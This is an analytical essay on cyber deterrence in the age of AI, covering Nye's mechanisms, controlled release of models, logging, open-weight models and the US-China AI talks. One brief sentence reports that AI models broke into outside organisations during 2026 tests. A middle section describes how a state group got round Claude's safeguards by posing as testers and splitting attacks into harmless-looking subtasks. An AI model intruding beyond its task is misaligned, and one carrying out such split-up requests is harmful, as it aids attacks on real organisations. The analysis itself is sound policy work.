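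### Four reasons not to attack

Deterring someone means convincing them that they would lose more from an attack than they could expect to gain. *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (Nye, 2017) describes four mechanisms that can do this.

| Mechanism | Why the attacker holds back | Whom Nye thought it could influence |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Fear of retaliation, sanctions or prison | States and criminals |
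| Denial | The attack would probably fail or cost too much | Criminals and small states, but not the best intelligence services |
| Entanglement | A successful attack would also hurt the attacker | Major states such as China; North Korea much less |
| Norms | Other countries would condemn the attacker | Major states and some non-state groups |

Nye didn't use a formula, but his mechanisms fit into one. An attack looks worthwhile if:

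p × (B − E) > C + q × (S + R)

Here *p* is the chance of success, *B* is the attacker's gain from success, and *E* is the harm that success would do to the attacker. *C* is the resources an attempt takes. *q* is the chance that someone identifies the attacker, *S* is the punishment that would follow, and *R* is the loss of reputation.

Denial lowers *p* or raises *C*. Punishment and norms depend on *q*, so they are weak against an attacker who expects to stay anonymous. Entanglement works even if nobody learns who was responsible. All these values are the attacker's estimates, which may be wrong. If Brightgate quietly fixes its gateway, the fix can stop an attack but can't deter a gang that doesn't know about it.

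### Doubts about deterrence

Much of deterrence theory comes from the Cold War, when a government could usually expect to know who had launched a nuclear missile. Martin Libicki, a researcher at RAND, doubted that threats of punishment would work as well against hackers, and argued in a 2009 book that defence rightly plays the greater role. The victim of a cyberattack may not know who attacked, what it could damage in retaliation, or how long it could keep retaliating. Libicki described a range of escalating responses, from diplomacy through economic pressure, cyberattacks and physical force to nuclear weapons. In 2014 he and two colleagues concluded that the ability to attack would probably outpace the ability to defend, which would also weaken deterrence by denial.

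In *Deterrence is Not a Credible Strategy for Cyberspace*, Fischerkeller and Harknett (2017) went further, arguing that a strategy of waiting and threatening doesn't suit cyberspace because rivals there are in constant contact. They proposed *persistent engagement*, in which a country continually conducts cyber operations to gain an advantage over its adversaries. IDA, an American defence research institute, adds in a summary that this activity could help define responsible behaviour.

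The two sides have since moved closer together. Nye wrote in *Deterrence in cyberspace* (The Strategist, 2019) that persistent engagement also strengthens deterrence, because it raises adversaries' costs. In *Initiative Persistence as the Central Approach for US Cyber Strategy*, Fischerkeller still puts persistence first but wants defence and deterrence alongside it.

A company that runs a closed model is similarly in constant contact with attackers. Anthropic, for example, can ban an account and retrain a filter within the same week without threatening anyone. These measures can contain attacks even if they deter nobody, but only while the attackers keep using Anthropic's service.

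### Denial

Nye's list of crime-prevention techniques, borrowed from the security expert Bruce Schneier, includes hardening targets and controlling tools. Controlled release is an attempt to do both.

Cheap attacks are hard to deter through controlled release. In the Cairn campaign of autumn 2026, each attempt cost about $4 and roughly one in twelve succeeded. If a break-in is worth $1,000 to a criminal, and we ignore the risk of arrest, each attempt brings in about $83 on average. Halving the success rate through better patching would spare half the victims, a great success for containment, but each attempt would still bring in about $42, so criminals would not be deterred. The success rate would have to fall to 0.4%, about a twentieth of what it was, before the attacks stopped being profitable.

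Denial should work better against attacks that need scarce specialists. A criminal group that would have to spend months learning how a power company's substations work might give up if each attempt also became less likely to succeed. The restricted model could have done some of that work, so withholding it keeps the attack harder. But the group may choose an easier victim, or postpone the attack if it expects to have an equivalent model soon.

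Patching can also set back attackers whom nobody has identified. Nye points out that if a victim publishes the code used against it and everyone patches the flaw, the attacker loses a weapon that may have been expensive. Project Glasswing may have had the same effect without an attack occurring first. If an intelligence service had been saving the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw for a future war, the patch made its exploit useless on every updated machine. However, an attacker who expects to lose an exploit soon has a reason to use it before then. There is no public evidence that this happened after Anthropic announced Glasswing.

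Nye also counts resilience as a form of denial, because an attacker gains less from damage that the victim can quickly repair. Spare transformers and the ability to run pumps by hand both add resilience.

The cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, gave similar advice on 22 June 2026. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) warned that advanced AI would transform attack and defence within months. It urged organisations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, patch faster, replace unsupported equipment and rehearse their response to a break-in. The agencies said patching delays are especially risky for operational systems with long update cycles. They told organisations to assume that some attacks would succeed, and did not mention deterring attackers or restricting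 models.

### Punishment and the evidence in logs

A government has to identify an attacker before it can punish them. Nye describes a data theft at the bank JPMorgan Chase that many people blamed on Russia. The US Justice Department later identified the culprits as a criminal gang led by two Israelis and an American, so retaliating against Russia would have been a serious mistake.

The operator of a closed model may have evidence that victims lack, such as logs of what a user asked for, when, from which account and against which targets. An attacker can use false names and stolen accounts, but can't be sure how much the operator noticed. Nye thinks such uncertainty helps deterrence, because an attacker never knows how convincing its deception was. He also expects private investigators to help governments, which can cite the investigators' findings instead of revealing their own secret sources.

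The best-documented test of deterrence is the September 2025 campaign that Anthropic attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude against roughly 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies.

The group's operators chose the targets and posed as defensive testers. Their software split each attack into small tasks that looked harmless by themselves, then gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work, sometimes making several requests a second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, and writing and using an exploit, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. People also decided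 when to use stolen passwords and which data to take. They had to check Claude's results because it sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a discovery.

The sustained activity triggered Anthropic's detection systems. Over the next ten days, the company worked out the extent of the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and shared information with the authorities. It then improved its classifiers and began developing systems to detect such attacks earlier. Anthropic could connect attacks on many organisations, whereas a single victim would probably have seen only the attack on its own network.

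This was a late success for containment because the group had already broken into some of its targets. Evidence suggested that it had also passed its continuing access to other teams, and banning Claude accounts would not remove those teams from the victims' networks.

The case for deterrence is weaker. Anthropic does not mention any arrests, charges or sanctions in its report. Another intelligence service could reasonably conclude that the penalty for getting caught is a banned account and bad publicity. Anthropic also does not explain how it knew that the group worked for the Chinese state, which makes retaliation harder to justify to the public. The US government had this problem after North Korea's 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Many technical experts doubted its accusation. A press leak suggesting that American spies had access to North Korean networks made the accusation more believable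 but exposed the source.

Bans and publicity did not end the misuse of Claude. Anthropic published another misuse report in September 2026, and the malware catalogue Malpedia links 37 of the company's case labels to that report. Some of those cases may not involve hacking, and nobody can count the people who decided not to misuse Claude.

When an attacker runs an open-weight model privately, most of this evidence never reaches anyone else. The requests and answers stay on a machine that the attacker controls and can wipe, and Z.ai receives no copy. Knowing who had downloaded GLM-5.3 would help little, because people can pass copies on. Investigators can still examine what the attack leaves on the victim's network, such as malicious files and the addresses of the machines that connected to it. But they can't see the attacker's exchanges with the model unless the attacker leaves a server exposed,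 as the South Korean bank attacker did, or rents the model from a company that keeps logs.

Since the release of GLM-5.3, an attacker who wants a browser exploit gives up much less by avoiding Claude. Logging by closed services may therefore deter attackers from using those services without deterring the attacks.

### Entanglement and norms

Nye argues that a Chinese attack on the American power grid would also damage China, because the two economies depend on each other. The Communist Party's legitimacy rests heavily on economic growth, so China's leaders have something to lose even if nobody retaliates. North Korea trades much less with the rest of the world and would lose less. Withholding Mythos Preview from the public did not change these relationships.

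Norms could matter more for infrastructure. Nye thought banning cyberweapons would be almost impossible, because the same program can be legitimate or malicious depending on its user and nobody could verify that a stockpile was gone. Dual-use AI models have the same problem. Nye preferred a taboo on attacking certain targets, such as power and water systems in peacetime. In July 2015, a United Nations expert group focused on restraining attacks on civilian targets. The group included every state with significant cyber capabilities, and G20 leaders later endorsed its report. The first attack on Ukraine's power grid came five months after the report.

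Another agreement from 2015 went somewhat better. The United States had charged five Chinese military officers with stealing commercial secrets and was threatening sanctions. In September, Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would knowingly support such theft for economic advantage. China had previously refused to treat commercial spying as a separate category, so its stated policy clearly changed. Nye was less sure that its behaviour had changed. The agreement suggests that norms work better when backed by a credible threat of punishment.

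AI-enabled attacks became a subject for US and Chinese leaders in 2026. *What the US-China AI talks are really about* (Stan, 2026) cites anonymous sources who told reporters that curbing AI-directed cyberattacks was at the top of Washington's agenda. The American proposal reportedly asked AI companies in both countries to "police themselves" and share information that would help stop attacks from spreading.

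On 20 September, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng agreed to set up a formal dialogue and an "incident line". *US, China to meet again on AI safety in two months* reports that Bessent also wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, including uncontrollable agents and non-state hackers. Trump and Xi confirmed the dialogue and the communication channel at their Washington summit that week. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House account, and Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports much the same terms from the Chinese side.

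The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to the Chinese account in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks together and keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Human involvement alone doesn't protect infrastructure, because a person can approve an attack on a power station.

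The communication channel may be most useful when nobody intended an attack. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks how either country would convince the other that AI agents had entered the other's infrastructure by accident. The worry is realistic because both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations during tests in 2026. Tsinghua CISS, a security centre at a Beijing university, also warns that governments could mistake an AI-related incident for deliberate escalation. A call could prevent retaliation for an accident, but the two sides must first agree on what counts as an incident and who will take the call.

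Governments can also use such a channel to issue threats. Eight days before the 2016 US election, the Obama administration reportedly used a hotline to warn Russia about its hacking. Russian activity then seemed to slow, and the administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals. A pause in attacks after an AI-related warning would be just as hard to interpret.

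Neither summit is known to have produced a promise to leave civilian infrastructure alone or to withhold capable models. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models among the issues the dialogue still has to address. Kyle Chan, a researcher at Brookings, told AFP that an AI arms control treaty was very unlikely for the foreseeable future. Developers might still establish a more modest norm by example. Z.ai's two-week delay and Moonshot's removal of cyber data suggest that some Chinese companies accept that open-weight releases call for precautions. If such precautions became normal, they would help contain attacks by delaying or weakening the tools, but they would not make attackers ashamed to target civilian infrastructure such as hospitals.

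### States and criminals

In February 2024, CISA, the NSA and the FBI warned that a Chinese state-backed group called Volt Typhoon had broken into the office networks of American communications, energy, transport and water organisations, and had kept access to some of them for at least five years. The agencies judged that the group was preparing to disrupt control equipment during a crisis or war. After getting in, it relied heavily on genuine accounts and on tools already installed on the victims' machines, which made it hard to notice.

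A group that already has this access doesn't need Mythos Preview to attack. It may be holding back because it fears retaliation or economic damage, or because it is saving the access for a war. A crisis over Taiwan could quickly change that, whatever Anthropic's release policy. Patching also wouldn't necessarily remove intruders who log in with genuine passwords. Defenders could help contain the threat by using a strong model to search their records for such intruders, but a state that feared discovery might respond only by hiding more carefully.

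Michael Hayden, a former director of the CIA, worried less about China doing catastrophic damage to infrastructure than about "renegade lower-tier nation-states that have nothing to lose". Entanglement and norms do little to deter such governments. Denial might deter them. Nye expects it to work on small states, and a country with few skilled hackers could gain a lot from a strong model. Controlled release may therefore be more useful against North Korea than against China, at least until North Korean hackers can download a comparable model. Two North Korean groups were already using the attack tool ARTEX by November 2026.

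Criminals care less about politics and more about making money and staying out of prison. Police don't have to catch them all, because a few dramatic convictions may deter others. Nye's example is Ross Ulbricht, who ran an anonymous online black market called Silk Road and received a long prison sentence. A closed service's logs could help police build similar cases, if the criminal lives where police can make an arrest. A ransomware gang whose government tolerates it has less to fear, even if investigators know its members' names.

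Some criminals also depend on their victims staying in business. Nye compares them to parasites that suffer if they kill their host. A gang that wants a ransom from a water company needs the company to be able to pay, and probably doesn't want the attention that a week without water would bring. The gang therefore has a reason to limit the damage, but not to leave the company alone.

### Whether restriction provokes rivals

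A government may see a restricted foreign model as a threat. Glasswing's named launch partners were all based in the United States, and the US government now helps vet members of Anthropic's top access tier. Officials in Beijing could suspect that American agencies are using the model to find flaws in Chinese power stations as well as to protect American ones. They would then have a strong reason to fund an equivalent model, and perhaps to use it.

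Chinese commentators have made a related argument about American restrictions in general. Asia Times reported in July that they expected further curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. Nye writes that the American embargo on Japan contributed to the attack on Pearl Harbor, because Japanese leaders came to fear that avoiding the risk of war would let their country be strangled. Restricting an AI model is far milder than an embargo, but cutting off foreign users still gives them less to lose from a confrontation.

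Restriction can't explain much of the Chinese progress in 2026. Chinese developers were already competing with American ones before April, and a strong coding model is worth building for commercial reasons alone. GLM-5.2 came out only about ten weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Even with a general release, China would have had a reason to build its own model, since an American company could withdraw access at any time. The June directive, which led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide, probably demonstrated that risk more clearly than Glasswing did.

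American officials have made it harder to present restriction as purely defensive. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks was for American laboratories to keep their lead. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also reports that the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips three days before the meeting. China has drafted its own export controls on AI.

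Letting Chinese hospitals and power companies use an American model to find flaws in their own systems might ease some of the suspicion. Brookings lists Chinese access to American models as another unsettled issue for the dialogue. But Anthropic would have to trust a Chinese power company not to share its account with the state's hackers, and the power company would have to trust an American supplier with a list of its weaknesses.
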